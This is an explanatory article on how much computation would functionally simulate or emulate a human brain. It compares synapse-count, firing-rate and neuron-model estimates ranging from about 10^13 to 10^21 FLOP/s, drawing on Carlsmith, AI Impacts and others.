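# How much computation would functionally simulate a human brain: the estimates, and where critics and proponents agree

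## What is being estimated, and in what units

Most estimates of the computing speed needed to match a human brain fall between 10^13 and 10^18 operations per second. The top of that range is a hundred thousand times the bottom, and a few estimates lie far outside it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^43, the highest for a simulation that follows single molecules. The number has mattered mostly to people who forecast when machines will equal human intelligence. One of them, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, claimed in a 2011 exchange with Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen that proponents and critics agree on it. Some of the spread reflects ignorance about the brain, but much of it comes from people using different units or answering different questions.

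### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most incoming signals arrive on branches called dendrites. One long fibre, the axon, carries signals away and splits at its end into many terminals, each of which meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap. The neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for a millisecond or two. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The synapse's weight is the size of this effect, and weights change with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends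 per second, in hertz (Hz).

Most estimates start from the number of neurons, the number of synapses and the average firing rate, and only the neuron count is known to much better than a factor of ten. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that so small a sample supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study with the same technique, on five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained why the two ranges barely overlap. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, still defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent 2025). The disagreement hardly matters for computing estimates, because the whole disputed range, from 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6.

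Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Most published totals lie between 10^14 and 10^15. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, derives a narrower range. Sampling studies estimate that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain would therefore have about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use, which gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

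People often apply the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain, which gives 7 × 10^14 synapses, but this is probably a mistake. Only about a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review. The most common kind, the granule cells of the cerebellum, have only a few synapses each, while the cerebellum's Purkinje cells have up to 200,000, so the average depends heavily on which neurons are sampled. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a study that found nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron in small cubes of cortex. Synapse density also suggests a higher count for the neocortex than 1.4 × 10^14. At the 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre that *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes, that many synapses would fill only about 210 cubic centimetres, much less than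 the neocortex occupies. The wide range of 10^14 to 10^15 is therefore safer to use.

Firing rates cause the most trouble, because the maximum is so far above the average. Some neurons can spike 500 times a second or more, but AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

The best argument for such low numbers is about energy. AI Impacts explains that in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the cortex's glucose consumption to estimate how much energy goes to the pumps that restore a neuron's ions after spiking. He divided that by the pumping energy needed for one spike and got 0.16 Hz. Even when he chose every parameter to make the energy per spike look low, he got only 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body does.

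*Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reports that electrodes in living human cortex typically record firing rates of 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, though some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. These recordings probably overestimate the average, because experimenters notice the neurons that fire. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* notes that in some areas up to 90% of neurons may spike less than once in ten seconds, while a small minority fire most of the spikes. Using 100 Hz instead of the average rate raises the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of about a hundred.

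### Four units that do not quite convert

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, is the usual measure of speed for supercomputers and AI chips. An estimate for the brain in FLOP/s is the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to do each second to get the same result as the brain. It does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

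The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates, 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is a single step of a processor's program. Many instructions fetch a number from memory, compare two values or jump to another part of the program, and do no arithmetic. On modern chips, a single instruction can also do many additions at once.

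Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second (cps), is looser still, because he does not give "calculation" one fixed meaning. His 1999 estimate, as Carlsmith quotes it, counts calculations performed by synapses, with each of 100 trillion connections performing 200 a second. A 2005 estimate instead counts calculations performed by a computer, scaling up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that needed about 10^8 cps.

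The fourth unit is biological: the synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The number of FLOP needed to simulate it depends on what one thinks matters about it. If the spike only shifts the next neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, one addition is enough. Kurzweil's highest estimate is a thousand calculations per event.

Two older estimates show how much the bookkeeping alone can do. Both count synaptic events. Robert Freitas, in 1996, treated each event as one bit, got 10^14 bits per second, and then packed the bits into the 64-bit words of the largest supercomputers of the day, which brought him down to about 10^12 FLOP/s. Nick Bostrom, in 1998, gave each event five bits and counted every bit as an operation. The same event is therefore worth five operations to Bostrom and a sixty-fourth of one to Freitas. That is a factor of 320 before either has said anything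 different about neurons. (They differ about those too, and Bostrom's total is about 10^17.)

Even a FLOP has no fixed precision. The standard is 32 bits, but many chips can also use 16 or fewer and run faster when they do, so one chip can have several FLOP/s ratings. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for a synapse, since one study he cites found evidence for at least 4.7 bits there and others suggest fewer. Converting an estimate from one unit to another always involves such a guess, so close estimates in different units are only weak evidence that the researchers agree.

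FLOP/s also leaves out the memory a computer needs and the time it takes to move data to the processors. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, running a large brain simulation, lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that operations per second become a less useful measure once moving data takes more resources than computing with it. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep every processor busy, so a machine that has the right FLOP/s but lacks either could still be too slow.

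### Enough, the least, or a copy

Someone who asks how much computation a brain is equivalent to may want to know an amount that would be enough to match its abilities, the smallest amount that could match them, or the amount needed to copy a particular person's brain. There is no reason to expect the three answers to be the same.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between an amount of computation that is enough and the least that would be enough. Suppose a town wants a second bridge and the existing one contains 100,000 bricks. That many bricks would be enough for the new bridge, but a better design might need half as many, and counting the bricks in the old bridge wouldn't reveal that. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes no sense until someone specifies what the comparison is for. Estimates based on the brain's own mechanisms are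 like counting the bricks. A sound estimate of this kind gives an upper bound on the minimum computation needed, but little information about how far below that bound the minimum lies. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the minimum to be close to the bound for at least some tasks, on which he thinks the brain is nearly as efficient as possible and uses most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim, and it would be very hard to test.

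Carlsmith uses "abilities" to mean tasks specified by their inputs, required outputs and a time limit, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour. The definition does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. The estimates also leave out the difficulty of writing the machine's software, which they assume already exists.

Copying a particular brain requires more computation than simulating general human competence, because the copy must also have that person's memories and habits. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated 10^14 to 10^15 cps for general competence, based on programs that do the work of particular brain regions, and gave 10^19 cps as an upper bound for a simulation that preserves a personality.

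One way to imitate a pocket calculator is to write a program that does arithmetic. When the user presses the equals key, the program performs one addition and shows the sum. Another way is to model the chip, transistor by transistor. If the chip has 5,000 transistors and its clock ticks 100,000 times a second, the model must update 500 million transistor states every second, even when nobody is pressing the keys. Both programs display the same digits. The arithmetic program corresponds to a functional simulation of the brain, which reproduces what the brain or a region of it does with its inputs and ignores the individual neurons. The transistor model corresponds to whole brain emulation, which rebuilds one particular brain from its parts in enough detail to behave as that brain does.

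The modeller also has to choose what counts as a part. Simulating the electrons in the calculator's transistors, rather than the transistors themselves, would take enormously more computation to do the same sums. A brain model can represent regions, neurons, the branches of neurons, or molecules, and this choice accounts for most of the very high estimates.

Simulating the device's arithmetic directly takes less computation than copying its transistors, but the programmer must know that the device does arithmetic, which someone copying the transistors need not know. For most of the brain, neuroscientists do not know what the circuits are computing, and watching them more closely may not be enough to find out. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, where they could observe and alter anything they liked. The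 methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip organises its processing.

Emulation has its own advantage, which Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may catch the writer's style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions and it will probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. The diary simply contains too little information to fix the state of the brain that wrote it. (Zanichelli and colleagues call the first kind of model just a "simulation", and many writers use the two words interchangeably.)

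### Running, training and storing

The figures between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP per second are estimates of how fast a finished program would have to run to keep pace with a living brain. They don't include training, the process by which a machine-learning system acquires its abilities from data. Training is measured in total FLOP, and the total can be vastly larger than the figure for running the system. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself during training. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like program might therefore be far too slow to train one.

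Storage is a separate quantity, and estimates of it also depend on what is to be stored. At one byte per synapse, AI Impacts (2015) gets 180 to 320 terabytes for the whole brain. Nowinski estimates the storage needed for a wiring diagram, which records which neurons connect to which. His full version takes 14 bytes per synapse, mostly for the identity numbers of the two neurons, and needs 0.6 petabytes (600 terabytes) for 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Across all his assumptions about neuron counts, synapse counts and how much to record about each synapse's place and size, the total ranges from 0.14 to 95 petabytes. The microscope images needed to trace such a diagram would take up far more space, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 million petabytes) for one human brain. An emulation would have to start from data of that kind, but a functional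 simulation could do without the scan if somebody knew what to program.

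## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing speed is to multiply three numbers:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second × operations per synaptic event

Each synapse receives spikes at the firing rate of the neuron that sends them. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and the average neuron fires once a second, 10^14 synaptic events happen every second. The last number in the formula is how many operations a computer needs to process each event. The total is 10^14 FLOP/s if one addition is enough, and 10^16 FLOP/s if each event takes a hundred operations.

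Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this kind, dating from 1989 to 2017. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, in several different units, and he attributes most of the spread to the synapse counts and firing rates used. Hardly any of it comes from differences in method. The nine together are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because if counting synaptic events is the wrong approach, all of them are wrong.

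### How many events per second

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses by scaling up from small samples, so the result depends a good deal on which samples they use. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) assumed 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre in a neocortex of 190,000 square millimetres by 2.5 millimetres. This gives 3.3 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex alone, more than twice the 1.4 × 10^14 from the sampling studies. The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 allows for an error of about a factor of three either way from 3 × 10^14.

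Researchers estimate firing rates by recording from neurons or by working from the brain's energy supply, and recording gives higher numbers. *Mean action potential firing rates of cortical neurons in freely moving rats*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database of biological quantities, gives a range of 0.15 to 16 spikes a second, with averages of 1.5 to 4 for whole populations. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* gives tens to hundreds of spikes a second for the cells that researchers typically record in human patients. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.1 to 1.4 Hz reported elsewhere for living human cortex, unless it describes the most active cells at their peak rates. To correct for the less active cells that electrodes miss, AI Impacts takes rates recorded in cats and macaques that were watching videos and divides them by ten, which gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes a second.

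Lennie's energy-based average of 0.16 spikes a second avoids the problem of missed cells, because every spike uses energy whether or not anyone records it. A spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. About half of that goes to the currents that the spike sets off in the receiving neurons, and a third to moving the spike along the axon. Holding the cells at their resting voltage takes three quarters of the ion pumps' energy, which leaves little for spikes.

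On this account, rat recordings are a poor guide to human firing rates because a spike takes 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron, and human cortex uses glucose at about a third of the rate of rat cortex. AI Impacts extends Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz to the whole brain by assuming that energy use rises in proportion to both volume and firing rate, and gets 0.29 Hz, without much confidence. Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 Hz allows for errors of this size. He thinks 10 Hz is possible, but only if Lennie's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred.

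The energy argument also links the synapse count to the firing rate, which the formula treats as independent. Lennie assumed that each neuron makes 17,500 synapses and that half the spikes arriving at a synapse fail to release any transmitter. With more synapses per neuron, each spike would use more energy, so the cortex could sustain fewer of them. The product of the highest plausible synapse count and the highest plausible rate may therefore correspond to a brain that needs more energy than it can get. Lennie's figures of 3.3 × 10^14 synapses and 0.16 spikes a second give about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events a second in the neocortex.

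### What one event costs

Researchers estimate the number of operations in a synaptic event by choosing a model of what the synapse does and counting the steps in that model, because no instrument measures the number directly.

The model that requires the least computation treats each spike arriving at a synapse as a single addition. Some people prefer to treat the synapse as multiplying its input by its weight, as artificial neural networks do. Because a spike is either present or absent, the input is always one or zero and the multiplication adds no computation, so Carlsmith keeps one FLOP as his low figure.

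In a real synapse, however, the effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, because the channels that the transmitter opens take time to open and close. Two spikes that arrive close together can therefore add up differently from two that arrive far apart. In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar, who designs brain-inspired electronics, estimated that modelling this takes at least 40 FLOP per spike. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the effect with little computation or leave it out. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything else he may have missed.

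He may have missed the role of chance in synaptic transmission. The probability that an arriving spike releases a given packet of transmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, depending on the synapse. If the brain needs only noise of roughly the right size, a simulation can draw a random number from a simple distribution, which takes very little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it was an open question whether the brain does something more elaborate with this randomness.

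### The published estimates compared

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. At 200 calculations per second per connection, that gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a figure he still used in 2001. The rate of 200 per second is close to the fastest a neuron can fire. After a spike, a neuron can't fire at all for 1 to 2 milliseconds, and for 3 to 4 milliseconds it needs an unusually strong stimulus. According to AI Impacts, this limits most neurons to a maximum somewhere between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. Kurzweil's 2005 version of the calculation, rounded to 10^16, gives each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which is equivalent to 200 calculations per second.

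If the average neuron fires once a second instead of 200 times, his 10^14 connections and one calculation per event give a total of 10^14 calculations per second. The entire 200-fold reduction comes from replacing a rate that some neurons reach in a burst with the rate that the average neuron sustains. Lennie calculated that the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy to sustain an average of 100 spikes a second. At 200, the same arithmetic gives nearly 160 times.

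The Foresight Institute's *HEPP* ("human equivalent processing power") makes an estimate similar to Kurzweil's. It multiplies up to 100 billion neurons by up to 10,000 connections each and up to 100 firings a second, which gives 10^17 per second. It then lowers this to 10^16 because each factor is an upper limit and the brain isn't always fully active. Lowering the estimate is right, but the size of the reduction is a guess, and the firing rate alone would justify a much larger one.

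Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed 10^15 synapses at about 10 impulses a second, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second. A calculation he made from the brain's energy use gave a slightly lower figure. He assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil but a twentieth of the rate. These differences largely offset each other, so his synapse-based estimate is half of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. Merkle thought neither MIPS nor megaflops was quite appropriate for a brain, so he left the result in synapse operations. He regarded a synapse operation as rather low-level and intuitively less powerful than an addition.

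Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, converted synaptic activity into computer instructions to estimate what the simulation would cost. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^4 inputs each, firing a few tens of times a second, and rounded the product to about 10^16 connections per second. He wrote that the computing power needed to process them "can only be guessed", and guessed ten instructions per connection, or 10^17 instructions per second. Using the processors he expected within ten years, the simulation would need ten million of them at perhaps $100 each, for a total of a billion dollars. He concluded that the project would succeed only if engineers could build the neural algorithms directly into hardware and so cut the cost by several factors of ten.

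Carlsmith uses ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse, which give 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The high end is ten thousand times the low end, with a factor of ten from the synapse count, ten from the firing rate, and a hundred from the operations per event.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per event | Total per second |
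|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil's synapses at an average rate | 10^14 | 1 | 1 calculation | 10^14 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Furber | 10^15 | about 10 | 10 instructions | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 FLOP | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 FLOP | 10^17 |

Furber's estimate and the high end of Carlsmith's range are both 10^17 by coincidence. Furber assumes that neurons fire ten times as often, but that each synapse needs a tenth as much computation per spike. With one spike a second, Furber would have got 10^16 and Merkle 10^15. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark assumed one spike a second, 10^11 neurons and 10^4 connections per neuron, and got 10^15 FLOP/s, although he warned of many poorly understood complications.

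### Updating on spikes or on a clock

Every total in the table depends on the computer doing no work at a synapse until a spike arrives there. A program can do this by processing a neuron's synapses only when that neuron fires, adding each synapse's weight to the voltage of the cell on the other side.

A program can skip updating a synapse between spikes if the synapse stays the same, or if it changes so regularly that the program can calculate the change later. For example, if the effect of a spike fades by a fixed fraction every millisecond, the program can calculate what remains after 500 milliseconds without a spike in one update instead of 500, with no loss of accuracy.

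Other simulators divide time into short steps and update every synapse at every step, whether or not it receives a spike. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and the total computation is that number multiplied by the operations per update. At Carlsmith's firing rates, only one step in 1,000 to 10,000 has a spike, so for the same work per update, updating at every step takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as updating only when a spike arrives. This choice can matter more than the combined uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates. Several experts, including Henry Markram, who led one of the largest efforts at detailed brain simulation, assume updates at every step by default.

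A program can also mix the two, as an IBM group did in a 2009 simulation of cortex that updated neurons about once a millisecond and synapses only when a spike arrived. The saving is limited because updating 10^11 neurons a thousand times a second still takes 10^14 neuron updates per second, about as many as the synaptic events in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Each neuron update can take from a few operations to millions, depending on how detailed the model is.

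Updating a synapse at every time step is hard to avoid when something there keeps changing in ways that no simple rule sums up. This can happen at electrical synapses, which join two neurons directly, so current can flow between them all the time. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could treat each one as a synapse that updates at every step. If chemical synapses update about once a second, electrical ones would have to be about a thousand times rarer to avoid dominating the total. Neuroscientists think they are much rarer, but a thousandfold difference may be too large to assume.

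Precise timing can also require shorter steps. Neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in a sound's arrival time. If the whole brain needed ten-microsecond steps, a clock-driven simulation of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would make 10^19 to 10^20 updates a second. Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare, or that the owl gets it by combining many less precise inputs. If either is true, most of the brain could be simulated with longer steps.

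Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second is about 200 times too high as a count of spikes, but it is reasonable for a simulation with rather coarse time steps. A computer would need exactly that many to update each of 10^14 synapses every five milliseconds, with one calculation per update.

Ordinary neural-network programs multiply whole tables of numbers, zeros included, so a silent synapse takes as much computation as an active one. Some newer chips skip the zeros. Carlsmith treats the wasted computation as an engineering problem and leaves it out of his estimate, which is fair for a question about how much computation would be enough in principle. But comparing his 10^13 with the rated speed of a real chip can understate the hardware needed, because the chip may use part of its capacity to multiply zeros.

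### What learning adds

The calculations above treat synaptic weights as fixed, apart from the extra margin in some of the higher figures. A program with fixed weights might be able to tie shoelaces, but it could not learn a new knot. An estimate meant to cover everything a brain can do must therefore include the computation needed for learning.

Simulating the growth and removal of connections takes little computation because these changes happen slowly. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) disappear over two weeks, and new ones form. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses turned over in two weeks, the brain would replace about 40 million a second. Even at a million FLOP per replacement, simulating this would take 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than passing spikes through the same synapses would take at one FLOP each.

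Changes in the weights are more frequent. The classic models are Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse depending on the recent activity of the neurons it connects. They take roughly 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Engineers train most artificial networks by gradient descent, which works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to an error. Carlsmith estimates that this about doubles the computation a network needs compared with not learning, though neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything similar.

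Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi's 2016 model gives each synapse several internal variables, some quick to change and some slow, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse. When another group added 30 such variables to each synapse of a learning program, the program ran only 1.5 to 2 times slower.

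From examples like these, Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same as for passing on the spike. This at most doubles his total, and he rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so his range stays at 10^13 to 10^17. He supports this by arguing that ordinary signalling, on his reading of Lennie, takes more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for everything else, so including learning should not much more than double the computation. He appears to have counted the spikes twice. Lennie's figures for signalling add up to 41%, with 28% for holding neurons at their resting voltage and 13% for spikes and what follows from them. The correction changes little, because the argument was already loose, since a chemical process can use almost no energy and still take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

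A larger risk is that simulating learning may require computation between spikes as well as during them. Some synapses change strength depending on which of two neurons fired first, by a margin of a few milliseconds, and the chemistry behind the change continues after the spike. If a program had to simulate that chemistry every millisecond at every synapse, each FLOP per step would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith considers learning one of the method's largest uncertainties, but he does not accept that ignorance about how the brain learns is by itself a reason to expect a high figure.

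### Testing the assumed factor

Better microscopes and electrodes will continue to narrow the estimates of synapse count and firing rate, but not of operations per event, because that number depends on how the rest of the brain uses the event. The direct test would be to replace a piece of an animal's brain with a model that uses one FLOP per event and see whether the animal still does everything it did before. A less direct test would be to check whether the model performs the same function as the real circuit, but nobody knows what function most circuits perform.

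Carlsmith tests the method on a chip whose speed is known, the V100 graphics processor, which researchers have used widely for AI. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is about 200,000 times too high. The correct figure is about five millionths of a FLOP per transistor per tick, which nobody would guess without knowing how the transistors combine into circuits that add and multiply.

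A synapse may well be closer than a transistor to a useful unit of computation, but there are signs that one FLOP per synaptic event could be too much. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program that could track those ten quantities directly would need far less than one FLOP per synaptic event. Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time. However, the animals in such experiments usually perform very simple tasks, which may partly explain why their brain activity looks simple.

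The estimate could also be too low. Synapses contain intricate molecular machinery that neuroscientists understand poorly, and some of them suspect it does a good deal of computing itself. If so, even 100 FLOP per event might not be enough.

There is so little evidence about how much computation an event takes that estimates depend heavily on where people place the burden of proof. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed start from simple models that have worked in a few places, such as the retina, and want good evidence before they add anything. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, starts from the full biological complexity and thinks the estimate should assume the worst case until someone shows which simplifications are safe.

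## How the estimate grows when neurons are modelled in more detail

Counting synaptic events treats a neuron as something that adds up its inputs and fires, which takes almost no computation. Real neurons do more, and simulating the rest raises the total. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that uses the brain as a unit of computing power, sets that unit at 10^16 FLOP/s. According to the paper, including dendritic processing, and then the slower effects of brain chemistry and non-neuronal cells, would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also lists exact timing and the chemical environment among the things that can affect a neuron, but uses Carlsmith's preferred 10^15 FLOP/s anyway. The computation each added detail requires is fairly easy to calculate, but it is much harder to find out whether the brain's abilities depend on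 that detail.

### From a threshold to ion channels

The simplest commonly used spiking model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It tracks one variable, the voltage. At each time step, the program adds the incoming current and lets the voltage leak part of the way back to its resting value. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

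This model cannot fire in bursts as some real neurons do. Izhikevich's model can, because it has a second variable that tracks the cell's recovery and four parameters that set the firing pattern. It takes about 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond with coarse time steps, but hundreds or thousands with the shorter steps needed for accurate spike times. The required accuracy can therefore affect the amount of computation as much as the choice of equations does.

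Neither model represents the ion channels that produce a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did that in 1952, with equations they fitted to the giant axon of the squid:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_L × (V − E_L)

V is the membrane voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current coming in. The other three terms are currents through the membrane: sodium, potassium, and a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that type of channel can reach, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own equation, of the form

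dm/dt = α(V) × (1 − m) − β(V) × m

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage, so the gates and the voltage keep changing each other, and the spike comes out of that feedback without anyone programming a threshold.

In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Izhikevich counted 120 FLOP for each step of 0.1 milliseconds. He allowed ten operations for every exponential, and the six rate functions contain one each, so they account for half the work. A second of simulated time has 10,000 such steps, which gives 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. For the whole brain:

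1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 86 billion neurons ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s

This is already the top of Carlsmith's range for counting synaptic events, and it does not yet include a single synapse.

The per-neuron figure is easy to misuse. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a fruit fly's brain has 10^9 synaptic events a second, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes a second. It then multiplies this by 1.2 × 10^6 to get 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But 1.2 × 10^6 is already a rate per neuron, so it should be multiplied by the number of neurons, about 100,000, which gives 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The published figure is therefore ten thousand times too high for a simulation with single-compartment neurons. The same mistake would raise the estimate for a human brain from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

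More detail does not always give better predictions. In 2009 Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud described competitions in which modellers predicted when a real cortical neuron would spike in response to a fluctuating current. Simple threshold models did very well, provided that the threshold rose after each spike and then fell back. This is good evidence that the shape of the spike and the exact state of each channel matter little to the neuron's output. However, the experimenters injected the current straight into the cell body, whereas in a living brain most of the input arrives on the dendrites.

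### Dividing the neuron into compartments

A single voltage cannot describe a neuron with long branches, because a signal weakens and spreads out as it travels. Modellers therefore divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels, and calculate the current that flows between neighbours. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Applying Izhikevich's figure to each compartment, five compartments per neuron give a total of 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, and a thousand give 10^20 FLOP/s.

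The argument for modelling a neuron as several compartments is that some of its branches produce their own spikes. One cause is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only when transmitter has arrived and the local voltage is already high. Several inputs close together on one branch can therefore set off a much larger response than the same inputs scattered over the cell. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from surgically removed human cortex and found dendritic spikes that were strongest at a medium input and weaker when the input grew. Such a branch could in principle respond to either of two signals but not to both together, which a single unit that sums its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do.

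A model may not need a compartment for every small dendritic branch. Zanichelli and colleagues, drawing on Carlsmith, think that two to five compartments may often capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other, though they also mention models that could need hundreds. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave detailed models of several cell types realistic patterns of input. They reproduced the voltage at the cell body with over 90% accuracy by adding the inputs linearly and then applying one nonlinear function to the sum. The branches in the detailed models could behave in complex ways, but this made little difference most of the time. The remaining few per cent could still matter if the brain relies on rare events.

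The total also depends on how many neurons need such a detailed model. Well over half of the brain's neurons are granule cells of the cerebellum, which have only about four short dendrites each, so a thousand compartments per cell would be far too many. If only the roughly 20 billion neurons of the neocortex needed that many, the total would be 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s rather than 10^20.

Synapses account for most of the computation in large simulations now because there are so many of them. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, speculate that neurons may account for the larger share if modellers add learning and realistic dendrites.

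### Imitating one neuron with an artificial network

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate it. They started with an existing simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, one of the largest cells in the rat's cortex. The simulated neuron had 639 dendritic segments, and they gave each segment one excitatory and one inhibitory input. They ran the simulation with random input spikes and recorded when the neuron fired. Then they trained networks to predict the output spikes, to the millisecond, from the input spikes alone.

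A network needed five to eight layers to match the neuron model well. Carlsmith, working from an earlier version of the study, estimated that such a network needs about ten million FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the human brain needed its own network, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

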